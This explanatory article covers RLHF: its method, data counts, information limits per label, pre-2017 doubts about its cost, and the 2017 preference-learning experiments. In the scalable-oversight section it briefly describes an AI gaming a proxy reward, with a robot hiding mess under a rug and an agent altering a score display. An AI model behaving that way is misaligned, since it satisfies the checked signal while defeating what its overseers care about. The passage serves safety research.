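# Reinforcement learning from human feedback: why so little human data was enough

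## How RLHF works and how its data is counted

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method for training an AI system on people's judgments of its outputs. People compare two or more outputs and pick the better one. A second neural network learns to predict their picks by giving each output a score. Then, over many rounds of trial and error, the system produces outputs, the second network scores them, and training makes outputs like the high-scoring ones more likely. Companies have used RLHF on chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and researchers have used it on game-playing programs, simulated robots and image generators. Lambert's (2025) textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, traces some of the method's roots outside computer science, to economics, philosophy and optimal control.

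RLHF suits goals that are hard to specify and easy to recognize. Nobody has a formula for a good summary of a news story, but most people who have read the story can say which of two summaries is better. The method has needed surprisingly few of these judgments. Understanding why that is surprising requires knowing the steps of the method and what is being counted as "data", a word people in the field use for at least four different things.

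### Pretraining and supervised fine-tuning

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it outputs a probability for every token that might come next. A program draws one token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats. Pretraining uses an enormous collection of text to adjust the model's internal numbers, called parameters, so that the token that actually came next becomes a little more probable. *LoRA Without Regret*, a research post from the AI company Thinking Machines, puts the amount of text for today's leading models at tens of trillions of tokens.

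Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text, and that is not quite the same as answering. Given the line "Name some rare gems", it may list gems, or it may continue with "Name some common gems", because on the web such a line could easily appear in a worksheet of similar lines. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) calls the pretraining objective misaligned because predicting the next token of a web page is a different task from doing what a user wants. The paper describes InstructGPT, a family of instruction-following models that OpenAI built from its base model GPT-3. It is the running example here because it gives detailed counts of its data.

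Supervised fine-tuning comes next. People write good answers to a set of prompts, and the model trains on those answers with the same next-token objective as before. InstructGPT's training set had 12,725 prompts with demonstrations. Most demonstrations were short, and the answers to contractor-written prompts averaged 38 tokens. After this stage, the model mostly responds to requests by answering them.

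But *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) points out a weakness in imitation. The training objective doesn't distinguish between an important error, such as an invented fact, and a trivial one, such as using a different synonym from the one the human wrote. It also rewards the model for matching every demonstration, including the bad ones. To train for quality directly, somebody has to judge the model's own outputs.

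### Collecting comparisons

The fine-tuned model produces several answers to the same prompt, and a person compares them rather than grading each one. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, asked for absolute scores in early experiments but found that people had trouble making fine distinctions consistently. On synthetic tasks, comparisons were almost as useful as scores. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats replacing scores with comparisons as the central idea of RLHF.

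The format of the comparisons varies between projects. Stiennon and colleagues showed people pairs of summaries. Ziegler and colleagues showed four continuations of a text and asked for the best one, reasoning that this would get more information from each reading of the prompt. The InstructGPT labelers ranked between four and nine answers at a time. Other projects use a graded scale with steps such as "much better" and "slightly better", but Lambert notes in *Preference Data*, a chapter of the same textbook, that the project with the best-known eight-point scale still reduced each judgment to a plain A-or-B before training on it. Lambert also points out that comparisons are purely relative, so a model can learn from which answer is less wrong even when every answer on the screen is wrong.

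### Fitting the reward model

People can't judge every output during training, so a reward model scores the outputs instead. To build one, developers copy a language model and replace its last layer, which outputs token probabilities, with one that outputs a single number. They start from a language model because scoring text requires understanding it. They then train the network so that its scores agree as closely as possible with human comparisons of outputs.

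"Agree" needs a definition, and nearly everyone takes it from the Bradley-Terry model, a standard statistical model of paired comparisons. It assumes that each answer has a hidden score and that the difference between two scores fixes how often people prefer one answer to the other. Write $x$ for the prompt, $A$ and $B$ for the answers and $r$ for the score. Then

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

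The function $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of one half, and a large lead gives a probability close to 1. For a comparison in which a person preferred $y_w$ to $y_l$ (the winner and the loser), the loss is

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big),$$

and training minimizes its average over all the comparisons. The loss is small when the reward model gave the winner a clear lead, and it grows roughly in proportion to the lead when the model backed the wrong answer.

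The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the differences between scores. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) proves that adding the same amount to the scores of all the answers to a prompt changes neither the predicted preferences nor the best policy. A score of 1.5 therefore means nothing on its own. The InstructGPT team shifted the scale so that the human-written demonstrations had an average score of zero. The formula is also limited to one hidden score per answer, so if half of the raters reliably want brevity and the other half reliably want detail, it treats their disagreement as randomness.

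### Reinforcement learning with a penalty

In the last step, the model being trained is called the policy, the reinforcement-learning term for whatever chooses the actions. Lambert describes the loop in *Reinforcement Learning*. The policy receives a prompt and generates an answer. The reward model scores the answer, and a frozen copy of the starting model computes how probable the answer would have been before this stage began. An algorithm, usually proximal policy optimization (PPO) in the early work, then combines these numbers and slightly adjusts the policy's parameters to make better-than-average answers more likely. Each episode consists of one prompt, one answer and one score.

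The frozen copy is there for a penalty. The quantity that the policy maximizes isn't the bare score but

$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)},$$

where $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the policy gives to answer $y$, $\pi_0(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the starting model gives to it, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. At the start of training the two models are identical, the ratio is 1, its logarithm is 0, and there is nothing to pay. As the policy comes to favour an answer more than the starting model did, the cost of that answer rises. Averaged over the policy's answers, the logarithm is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another, hence the name KL penalty.

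Stiennon and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty term. It discourages the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer, and it keeps answers similar to those the reward model was trained on, where its scores are somewhat reliable. Ziegler and colleagues add a third reason, specific to their work. They asked people to judge only the style of a continuation and relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic, so the starting model defined that part of the task without human labels.

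Direct Preference Optimization, described by Rafailov and colleagues, trains the policy directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model, but it derives its loss from the same Bradley-Terry formula and the same penalized objective. RLHF also doesn't depend on language. A 2017 algorithm applied the core loop to clips of simulated robots and Atari games.

### A worked example

Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers, A and B. The reward model gives A a score of 1.5 and B a score of 0.4. The difference is 1.1, and $\sigma(1.1)$ is about 0.75, so the model predicts that people will prefer A three times out of four. If a person chooses A, the loss on that comparison is $-\log 0.75$, about 0.29. If the person chooses B, the loss is about 1.39, and training will pull the two scores closer together.

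The policy is now trained against these scores. In this example, the starting model produces A 20% of the time and B 80% of the time, and $\beta$ is 0.5. The table shows each answer's score after the penalty as the policy shifts toward A.

| Share of answers that are A | Penalized reward of A | Penalized reward of B |
|---|---|---|
| 20% (start) | 1.50 | 0.40 |
| 69% | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| 90% | 0.75 | 1.44 |

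At the start A gets a far higher reward, so training makes A more frequent. If the policy gave A 90% of the time, A would incur a large penalty and B, now much rarer than in the starting model, would get a bonus. The reward and the penalty balance when A's share is about 69%. Rafailov and colleagues restate the general result that the best policy under the penalty is the starting model with each answer's probability multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$ and then rescaled so the probabilities add up to 1. Here the odds of A against B start at 1 to 4, and multiplying them by $e^{1.1/0.5}$, roughly 9, makes them about 9 to 4.

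With a smaller $\beta$, the policy would shift further toward A, and at 0.1 it would almost always give A. InstructGPT's training used 0.02, which is much smaller than the values in this toy example, but the penalty still matters because a real answer has many tokens and the logarithms add up over all of them. At that setting, making each token of a 100-token answer 10% more likely than before adds a penalty of about 0.19.

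Under the multiplication rule, an answer that the starting model would never give keeps a probability of zero, because zero times anything is zero. The policy trained on this objective can therefore only reweight answers that already had some chance of appearing, however small.

### Four things that "amount of data" can mean

When someone claims that RLHF needs little data, or a lot, the claim could concern any of the following quantities.

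Human labels are the judgments themselves. They take people's time and cost money. Lambert's example of a smaller purchase is a contract of about $500,000, delivered over about six weeks. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) calls collecting them a critical bottleneck in RLHF.

Prompts are the questions or openings that the model responds to, and they need no human judgment. The InstructGPT team used 31,144 of them in the reinforcement-learning stage, all of which customers had typed into OpenAI's interface.

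Episodes are the attempts that the reward model scores. They take computing time, but nobody reads them. InstructGPT's training used 256,000 episodes, about eight for each prompt. Ziegler and colleagues ran 2 million episodes on tasks for which they had bought as few as 5,000 human labels, or up to about 400 automatic scores per label.

Pretraining text is the text the model learned from before RLHF began. People wrote most of it for other purposes and attached no judgments to it.

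RLHF has needed surprisingly little data only in terms of human labels. By the other three measures, it has always needed a lot. Someone who calls reinforcement learning data-hungry because it takes many episodes therefore doesn't contradict someone who calls RLHF data-efficient because it takes few labels.

Data counts in different papers can use different units, so they are comparable only after checking what one unit is. The InstructGPT reward model trained on rankings for 33,207 prompts. A ranking of $K$ answers contains $K(K-1)/2$ pairs, which is 6 pairs for four answers and 36 for nine, so these rankings yield between 199,000 and 1.2 million comparisons, minus the ties, which the team dropped. People made far fewer separate judgments than that. Ziegler and colleagues included validation labels in their totals, as well as repeat labels on the 5% of questions that they put to five different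 people. For the InstructGPT demonstrations, the team generated several training examples from one written instruction by sampling different sets of worked examples to go with it.

### How little a label can carry

Information theory measures feedback in bits, whatever its format. One bit is what a person learns from the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers were equally likely. A choice between two outputs therefore carries at most 1 bit, and picking the best of four, as in the work of Ziegler and colleagues, carries at most $\log_2 4 = 2$ bits. A ranking of $K$ outputs without ties selects one of $K!$ possible orders, where $K!$ is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to $K$. It therefore carries at most $\log_2 K!$ bits, which is about 4.6 for four outputs and 18.5 for nine.

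Ranking nine answers yields 36 pairs but at most 18.5 bits of information, because most of the pairs follow from the others. For example, if A beats B and B beats C, then A must beat C. When the InstructGPT team shuffled all the pairs together as if they were separate data, the reward model overfitted after a single pass, meaning that it memorized its training examples at the expense of accuracy on new ones. The team fixed this by keeping all the pairs from one prompt together in one training step.

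These are ceilings for a rater who never errs. If a label on a pair is right with probability $p$, and wrong at random otherwise, it carries at most

$$1 - H(p), \qquad H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p),$$

bits. The loss is steeper than intuition suggests. A label that is right 90% of the time carries 0.53 bit, at 75% it carries 0.19 bit, and at 60% only 0.03.

A realistic value of $p$ has to be inferred, because papers report how often raters agree with each other rather than how often they are right. The InstructGPT labelers agreed about 73% of the time. If two raters err independently and equally often, that rate implies that each is right about 84% of the time, which gives 0.36 bit per label. Both assumptions are doubtful. Raters share biases, which would raise agreement without making anyone more accurate. Errors also surely cluster on pairs that are nearly tied, which increases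 the information per label for a given average accuracy. For example, if raters never erred on half of the pairs and guessed at random on the rest, their average accuracy would be 75%, but the labels would carry half a bit each on average, provided one knew which pairs were the easy ones. An ordinary comparison perhaps carries between a fifth and a half of a bit, but this is only a guess.

The totals are tiny. The 5,000 best-of-four choices that Ziegler and colleagues used for a style task contain at most 10,000 bits, or 1,250 bytes, about the size of a longish paragraph of plain text. The 64,832 comparisons that Stiennon and colleagues released contain at most 8 kilobytes, or 1.5 kilobytes if the labels are 75% accurate. All the InstructGPT rankings would contain between 19 and 77 kilobytes, assuming perfect raters and no ties. Even at one bit per token, a modern pretraining run would supply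 tens of trillions of bits.

Demonstrations carry more information than comparisons on this measure. According to Thinking Machines, supervised learning provides information in proportion to the number of tokens, while the common kind of reinforcement learning provides about 1 bit per episode, however long the episode is. Ziegler and colleagues tuned GPT-2, which has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so each token could carry at most 15.6 bits and a 38-token demonstration at most about 600. The real figure is far lower because a language model already predicts most tokens well, but it seems unlikely to be as low as 1 bit.

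The many episodes in RLHF produce a lot of new text, but that text doesn't make up for the small amount of human data. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) explains why for mathematics problems with automatic right-or-wrong rewards, and the argument carries over to RLHF. The policy generated the answers itself, so without the reward they hold no useful signal for improvement. All the relevant information is in the reward, which carries at most 1 bit per answer if it is binary. In RLHF, the reward comes from a network whose knowledge of what people want came from the labels and from pretraining. Running 2 million episodes instead of 200,000 can convey that knowledge to the policy more completely, but it adds no human judgments.

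Counting bits puts an upper limit on how much information raters can convey, but it does not show how much that information affects the model. The essay *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) accepts the bit counts but argues that a few bits directly about the task can improve performance on it more than many bits about the next token, provided the base model can already almost do the task.

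## Before 2017: why human judgments looked too expensive to train on

Paul Christiano, who worked on this method at OpenAI from 2017, recalls in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (January 2023) that before 2017 most of the machine learning researchers he talked to thought it impractical to train AI on expensive human evaluations. Many people in alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend, thought so too. Christiano himself worried about later stages, when people might be unable to tell whether an advanced system's action was good. The skeptics weren't interested in such difficulties because they expected the method to fail earlier, for what he calls "more boring reasons".

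This is Christiano's own account of the conversations, written years later in an essay defending his decision to work on RLHF. He had a stake in describing experts as skeptical, because a demonstration that a method works is worth more if most experts doubted it would. He names no skeptics and doesn't spell out their reasons.

The reasons have to come from documents of the time, which are slanted. Outright skeptics had little reason to write papers about a method they weren't going to use, so most of the people who wrote about the expense of human feedback were trying to reduce it. Several of them, including Christiano, Jan Leike and Dario Amodei, went on to write the 2017 paper that reduced it.

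### Labelling 1,000 hours of play

In the 2010s, reinforcement learning took a great many trials. *Active Reinforcement Learning* (2020), which David Krueger, Leike and two colleagues first presented at a 2016 workshop, says that providing rewards by hand may be "labor intensive and costly" even if people judge only the situations that an agent actually reaches. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues call it "prohibitively expensive" to use human feedback directly as the reward, with a person supplying a judgment wherever a game would have supplied points, for systems that need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. *Provably Feedback-Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Active Reward Learning* (2023) notes that a person who evaluated every step of a typical agent would have to answer about a million questions, one for each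 step.

If an agent needs 1,000 hours of an Atari game, paying someone just to watch costs $7,250 at the US minimum wage of $7.25 an hour. Simulators also run much faster than people can watch. If the computer gets through the 1,000 hours in a day, 42 people have to watch at once, around the clock.

Judging a clip takes more care than watching it. The contractors hired by Christiano and colleagues compared pairs of video clips, each 1 to 2 seconds long, and took 3 to 5 seconds per pair on average. A thousand hours of play contains 1.8 million two-second clips, or 900,000 pairs, which would take another 1,000 hours to compare at 4 seconds a pair. Labelling every decision would take far longer. Atari games run at 60 frames a second, and agents of the period typically chose an action every four frames, so 1,000 hours of play contains 54 million decisions, or 27 million pairs. People take nearly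 as long to compare two still moments as two short clips, so this would take about 30,000 hours, or 15 years of full-time work.

| What the person compares | Judgments | Hours of work | Cost at $7.25 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every decision, in pairs | 27 million | 30,000 | $217,500 |
| All the play, in pairs of two-second clips | 900,000 | 1,000 | $7,250 |
| A sample of the play, in pairs of short clips | 5,000 | about 5 | about $36 |

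The labels for one Atari run would have cost $7,250, about 290 times the $25 that Christiano and colleagues estimated for computing. A company could afford that once, but research takes many runs. Labels for training agents on seven games, three times each, would have cost about $150,000 if every run worked the first time. Failed runs would have added to that.

Researchers also could not reuse the labels, as Christiano explained in *Efficient feedback*, an essay on Arbital. In image classification, people label a collection of pictures once, and researchers can then train any number of models on it. But when people judge a system's own behaviour, a new algorithm needs new labels because it gives different answers or gets into different situations. Even a single system needs new labels repeatedly as it changes during training. Christiano wrote that the expense already seemed "a serious obstacle"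 to research on controlling AI. The essay is undated, but it describes the remedy tested in the 2017 paper as something still to be tried.

A laboratory could afford to spend the $36 in the bottom row of the table on every experiment. But that pays for a person to watch only about four hours of play, or 0.4% of the total. The agent would need another source of rewards for the other 99.6%.

### LeCun's cake

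A second argument, that a reward contains very little information, would have applied even if labels had been cheap. Its best-known version is an image of a cake that Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Facebook, showed in December 2016 at NIPS, a leading machine learning conference. The cake was unsupervised learning, in which a machine predicts parts of its raw input, the icing was learning from labelled examples, and the cherry was reinforcement learning. According to *Highlights of NIPS 2016*, an attendee's report, the image was controversial and people often copied it as a joke.

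LeCun (2017) gave numbers for these sizes in slides from the following month, *A Path to AI*. He put reinforcement learning at "a few bits for some samples", supervised learning at 10 to 10,000 bits per sample, and unsupervised learning, such as predicting the next frames of a video, at millions. The Register's *Facebook's AI boss is on a mission to end spoon-fed machine intelligence* (2016) had already reported the figures for supervised and unsupervised learning from a talk he gave in September.

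The number of samples needed to train a large machine depends on how much information it has to predict in each one, a principle also quoted in Synced (2019). LeCun's slides support this with a calculation by Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks. The brain has about $10^{14}$ synapses, the connections whose strengths change as it learns, and a person lives for about $10^9$ seconds, which leaves $10^5$ synapses to set per second of life. An occasional reward provides far too few constraints to do this. Only the stream of perception could provide enough, so most learning must consist of predicting it.

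LeCun was talking about rewards in general, but human judgments are an especially bad case because they cost money. Points in a video game also carry few bits, but they are free, so an agent can collect them for as long as the computer runs. At no more than one bit each, the 900,000 human comparisons in the table would come to about 110 kilobytes, which is less than LeCun's figure for one sample of video prediction (though he warned that the video bits were unreliable). The affordable 5,000 comparisons would supply at most one two-hundredth of a bit for each parameter in a network with a million parameters. A network trained from scratch on so little data ought to memorize it and learn very little from it.

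LeCun was not an opponent of human feedback. One of his slides is headed "Not a jab at RL", and another proposes an agent with a trainable objective that estimates what its human trainers value. His cake can also support the opposite conclusion, that a cherry may be enough if something else has already taught the machine most of what it needs. In 2016 that was still a hope. LeCun's abstract for the talk, NeurIPS's *Predictive Learning*, describes learning from raw, unlabelled data as the challenge of the next several years. In Arbital's *Unsupervised learning and AI control*, Christiano advised working on the control problem with reinforcement learning and not assuming that progress in unsupervised learning would make it much easier.

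### Noisy raters

Human judgments are noisy because people click the wrong button, get bored and disagree with each other. In *Interactive Robot Education*, Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag designed a robot-training method to cope with the noise from an expert's "mistakes or disinterest".

If the mistakes are random, having several raters judge each comparison and taking the majority answer reduces errors, but it takes more labelling. Suppose each rater picks the better of two clips 75% of the time. A majority of three independent raters is right about 84% of the time, and a majority of five about 90%. Going from 75% to 90% therefore takes five times as much labelling, so the 1,000 hours become 5,000. Harder questions need even more raters, since those who are right 60% of the time reach only 68% in groups of five.

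The Bradley-Terry model also handles some mistakes badly, because it gives almost no probability to a wrong answer on an obvious pair. An inattentive rater can get even an easy pair wrong, and that error then counts as strong evidence that the scores are badly off. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed a constant 10% chance that the rater answered at random.

Repeating a judgment doesn't help when the trainer's standards drift. In *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, Knox and Stone (2009) called a trainer's feedback a "moving target" because the trainer probably expects more for the same praise as the agent improves. A decent move might earn approval in the first minute and nothing ten minutes later, and the average of those two signals would be wrong for both moments. They presented this rise in expectations as an untested conjecture, though they cited some evidence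 for it from earlier work.

Comparisons partly addressed this problem. In *Efficient feedback*, Christiano pointed out that absolute scores need constant readjustment as a system improves, whereas the same model of comparisons keeps working. As people's standards rise, they may stop calling either of two answers good but still prefer the same one.

### Values too complex for examples

Alignment researchers' main objection was that no affordable set of examples could specify what people want. Taylor and colleagues (2016), at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, listed specifying the right kind of objective as one of two major technical obstacles to alignment. Krueger and colleagues gave driving in a busy city and holding a conversation as examples of the difficulty. People judge these tasks using concepts such as "safety" and "enjoyment", but an agent without those concepts receives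 only pixels or words.

Thirty yes-or-no features of a situation, such as whether a pedestrian is near or the road is wet, can combine in $2^{30}$ ways, which is more than a billion. If the value of each combination could be unrelated to the others, the 900,000 comparisons in the table would cover fewer than two situations in every thousand, and each added feature would halve that share. Maximizing reward also leads an agent into unusual situations, so it would spend much of its time where nobody had given a judgment.

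But the argument relies on the word "unrelated". If the value of a situation is instead a weighted sum of its 30 features, there are only 30 weights to learn, and a few hundred comparisons might be enough. The number of examples needed to teach a value depends on how complicated the value is for the learner, which depends on what the learner has already learned. In 2016 no one could point to a learner that already had concepts like safety and enjoyment.

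In 2023, Christiano wrote that much of the older work on alignment is necessary only if RLHF is "prohibitively sample-inefficient". If ordinary judgments were enough to teach a system what people like, there would be less need to write human values down formally.

### What experiments had shown by 2016

Researchers had been training agents on human feedback for years, and on small tasks it was cheap. Knox and Stone's system, TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement), is the clearest case. A person watches the agent and signals approval or disapproval, for instance with buttons. At each time step the agent does the following:

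1. It reads any signal that the trainer has given since the previous step.
2. If there was one, it compares the signal with its own prediction and corrects the prediction slightly. It ignores silence, because the trainer may have stopped paying attention.
3. It takes the action for which it now predicts the most approval.

TAMER already used a learned reward model eight years before the 2017 paper, which let the agent keep acting on its trainer's judgments after the trainer had left. It doesn't plan ahead, because Knox and Stone assumed that a person who approves of a move has already considered its consequences. That assumption removes one of the hardest parts of reinforcement learning, working out which of many earlier actions led to a late reward.

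Knox and Stone tested it on two tasks, Tetris and Mountain Car, in which a weak car has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley. People with no programming background trained agents to a good standard in far fewer games than agents needed when learning on their own. The instructions for the Tetris trainers allowed about 10 minutes for practice and 15 for the real session. Lecture slides from the University of Texas at Austin list later successes at balancing a pole, playing a simplified form of soccer and steering a robot.

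The method had two limits that mattered for bigger problems. First, the predictor in these experiments was a linear model, a weighted sum of features computed from the game, much like the 30 weights above. Second, the person had to keep up with the agent. According to Knox and Stone, people had time to judge each action when steps were several seconds apart, but not when there were several steps per second, and an Atari agent makes about 15 decisions a second. Knox and Stone handled fast tasks by spreading the credit for each signal over the last few actions.

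Two other projects used comparisons. In *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries* (2012), Aaron Wilson, Alan Fern and Prasad Tadepalli showed a simulated expert two short runs that began in the same state and asked which was better. Their program kept a probability distribution over the policies the expert might have in mind and chose questions that would keep the number needed small. It learned effective policies on four benchmark problems. But as Christiano and colleagues noted, the expert's answers were drawn from the same statistical model that the program used to interpret them. The program also assumed that the target policy was a linear function of hand-coded features. An experiment like this can show that the inference works when its assumptions are true, but not that real people fit those assumptions.

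Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, also in 2012, had people compare complete runs. Their tasks were either small and discrete or had four degrees of freedom, and they too assumed a reward that was linear in hand-coded features. Christiano and colleagues collected about a hundred times as many comparisons in less than ten times as much human time, so the earlier experiments must have used only a few dozen judgments, each taking more than ten times as long. Learning from very little human data was therefore already possible in 2012 if the task was simple and a programmer had picked out the features that mattered.

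Much of this description of the older work comes from its successors, who had reason to stress the contrast with their own work. But the limits are also clear in Knox and Stone's own paper. Skepticism was reasonable in 2016 because no experiment in this line of work had combined real human raters, a task that took thousands of hours to learn, and a network that had to learn its own features.

### Scalable oversight

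*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Amodei, Chris Olah, Jacob Steinhardt, Christiano and two others, posed the research problem of how to train a system when people have limited time to judge its behavior, and named it scalable oversight. The paper's example is a robot that cleans offices. Ideally, the robot would learn from how happy the user would be after inspecting the room in detail for several hours. Nobody has time to do that for every training example, so the robot has to learn from signals that are quicker to check, such as whether any dirt is visible. A robot trained on that signal may hide the mess under the rug. Too little oversight therefore makes a system unsafe as well as slow to train, because the system can satisfy the substitute signal without doing what people care about.

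*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* proposed studying this problem as semi-supervised reinforcement learning, an idea taken largely from an earlier essay by Christiano. The agent sees its reward on only a small fraction of its steps or episodes, but its performance counts on all of them. Discarding the unlabelled episodes would make learning very slow. The aim was to learn almost as fast as if every episode had a label, and the most direct suggestion was to fill the gaps with a reward model's predictions. The paper suggested this might be "eminently feasible", since many reinforcement learning programs already contained a component that did something similar. In *Efficient feedback*, Christiano had called the same idea very straightforward but suspected that making it work well would be challenging.

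They also explained how an agent might learn a lot from a few labels. An Atari game shows its score on the screen, so an agent that asked for its true reward a few times could discover that the displayed score predicts it, and from then on read its reward off the screen without asking. The labels would only have to teach it which part of the screen to watch, not how to play the game. The danger is that an agent able to change the display without changing the real score would have a reason to do so.

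The paper proposed a sequence of experiments. Researchers would begin with toy control problems, such as balancing a pole, and reveal the reward on a random 10% of episodes. Next they would try Atari games and let the agent choose which moments to ask about, such as the frames in which enemy ships blow up. They would then move to a task with a more complex reward, perhaps robot locomotion, and if learning proved data-efficient enough, a human could provide the rewards directly.

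## 2017 and 2018: agents trained on a few hundred comparisons

A year after *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* proposed its sequence of experiments, Christiano and colleagues reported results from simulated robots and Atari games, with real people answering the questions. Their agents never received the true reward. The team also covered the score display with a black box, so the agents couldn't read the reward off the screen, as the 2016 paper had suggested agents might.

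### How the system worked

Three processes ran side by side:

1. The agent acted in its environment, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted it to earn more reward from the reward model.
2. The program cut pairs of short clips from the agent's behaviour and sent them to a person, who picked the better clip, called a tie or answered "can't tell".
3. The reward model trained on the answers collected so far, and the agent used the updated version.

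The agent moved at random at first, so people began by comparing clips of robots flailing. A quarter of the robotics comparisons came from this stage, as did the first 500 on Atari. Requests for comparisons then became less frequent but continued throughout training, so that some labels would cover situations that only a better agent could reach.

The clips lasted 1.5 seconds in robotics and 1.7 seconds, or 25 decisions, on Atari. A person judged a whole clip, but the agent needed a reward at every step. The team therefore defined a clip's score as the sum of the rewards that the model predicted for its steps. If $S_1$ and $S_2$ are the two sums, the predicted chance that a person prefers the first clip is

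$$P(1 \text{ beats } 2) = 0.9\,\sigma(S_1 - S_2) + 0.05.$$

This is the Bradley-Terry formula with the 10% chance of a random answer built in. Suppose the model scores one clip 8 points higher than the other, and the rater clicks on the lower-scoring one by accident. The loss would be about 8 under the plain formula, but here it can't exceed $-\log 0.05$, or about 3, so an accidental click affects training much less.

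With so few labels, a reward model risked memorizing them. The team trained three reward models, each on a different random resample of the comparisons, and averaged their outputs. They held out about 37% of the comparisons from each model. Whenever a model did much worse on those than on the ones it had trained on, the program constrained its parameters more strongly.

The program also used the three models to choose which pairs of clips to show people. It drew ten times as many candidate pairs as it needed and kept those on which the models' predictions differed most. If the models give the left clip a 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 chance of winning, a person's answer will show that at least one of them is wrong. If all three give it a 0.5 chance, their predictions agree that the clips are evenly matched, and the program is unlikely to select the pair.

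### What the comparisons achieved

| Task | Human comparisons | Raters | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight simulated robotics tasks | 700 each | Mostly contractors | Close to training on the true reward |
| Seven Atari games | 5,500 each | Contractors | Substantial learning on most, failure on Q\*bert |
| Backflips by a one-legged robot | 900 | The researchers | Repeated backflips with upright landings |
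| A two-legged robot running on one leg | 800 | The researchers | Learned |
| Keeping level with other cars in Enduro | about 1,300 | The researchers | Learned, with lapses when the background changed |

Each experiment with human raters took between 30 minutes and 5 hours of human time. Christiano and colleagues reported that less than 1% of the agent's experience was labelled. *Learning through human feedback* (Leike, Martic and Legg, 2017), DeepMind's announcement of the work, gives a figure of around 0.1%. That looks too low for Atari, where 5,500 pairs of 25-step clips contain 275,000 steps, or 0.55% of the 50 million that an agent took.

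For comparison, the team ran the same system with synthetic labels, which a program produced by checking which clip earned more true reward. In robotics, human labels were 50% to 100% as efficient as synthetic ones. On most Atari games, they did about as well as 40% fewer synthetic labels. Synthetic labels also cost nothing, so researchers have kept using them. According to *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (2026), most preference research in robotics still uses them in place of human labels.

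In two tasks, human comparisons produced better agents than the true reward did. The instructions for Ant, a four-legged robot, told raters to look first for an upright stance. Agents trained on their answers beat those trained on synthetic labels, although the true reward behind those labels also included a bonus for staying upright. Enduro awards points for overtaking cars, which an agent moving at random hardly ever does, so the score gives it little to learn from at first. Raters preferred clips in which the agent was merely catching up to other cars, which rewarded progress towards overtaking. The resulting agent outperformed the same algorithm trained on the game's own score.

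In Q\*bert, the player hops around a pyramid to change the colours of its blocks. The agent trained on human labels never cleared the first level, perhaps because such short clips of the game are confusing. With synthetic labels, the agent eventually did almost as well as one trained on the true reward. On Breakout and Space Invaders, even agents trained on synthetic labels never matched those trained on the true reward, though they improved a great deal.

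More puzzlingly, agents trained on 1,400 synthetic labels in the robotics tasks slightly outperformed agents trained on the true reward, from which the program had derived the labels. The team suggested that the reward model assigns reward to whatever usually comes before a reward, which makes learning easier. One of the conference's reviewers found this kind of explanation unsatisfying, because comparisons of clips should contain strictly less information than the reward itself. The published version of the paper by Christiano and colleagues adds two other possible explanations, a change in the scale of the rewards and a term in the training that encourages varied actions.

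The same reviews of the paper by Christiano and colleagues are rare evidence of how other researchers received the result at the time. One reviewer praised the method for needing "relatively little human interaction" to perform competitively with the true reward. The other two thought it added little to earlier work on preferences. None of them wrote that they had expected human labels to be too expensive, but reviewers mostly judge novelty and soundness, so this is weak evidence of what the field had believed.

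Each result with human labels came from a single run, and single runs are unreliable. *Lessons Learned Reproducing a Deep Reinforcement Learning Paper* describes how an outsider rebuilt the system over eight months, using about $850 of computing. Settings that had worked on the simplest test, moving a dot to the middle of a square, succeeded in only one of three repeat runs. The rebuilt system eventually worked, and its code page, *learning from human preferences*, lists an agent that learned to play Pong from synthetic labels and another that learned to keep level with the cars in Enduro from human labels.

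The backflip is the best-known result. It is also the most relevant to RLHF's purpose, because no benchmark supplied a reward for it. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) reports that the 900 answers took less than an hour, while the simulated robot went through about 70 hours of experience. The researchers also spent two hours writing a reward function by hand, which produced a backflip they judged much less elegant. They had also built the system and given the 900 answers themselves.

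### Why so few labels were enough

The person's answers train the reward model, whose scores train the agent. In an Atari run, the reward model learned from 5,500 human answers and scored 50 million steps, about 9,000 for each answer. Christiano and colleagues estimate that using a separate reward model cut the need for human interaction by a factor of roughly a thousand.

Reusing answers this way only helps if the reward model needs far less data than the agent does, as was the case in these tasks. To score Pong, a network only has to recognize a few visible events, while an agent playing it must find out which joystick movements, made many steps earlier, bring the paddle to the ball. The contractors were told in one sentence that the goal was to knock the ball past the opponent's paddle and not let it past the player's own. They were also told to judge only what happened in the clip, not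 how the agent had got there. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) describes this as separating what to achieve from how to achieve it. The agent has to work out which actions lead to a good outcome, and it can practise in a simulator without anyone having to watch.

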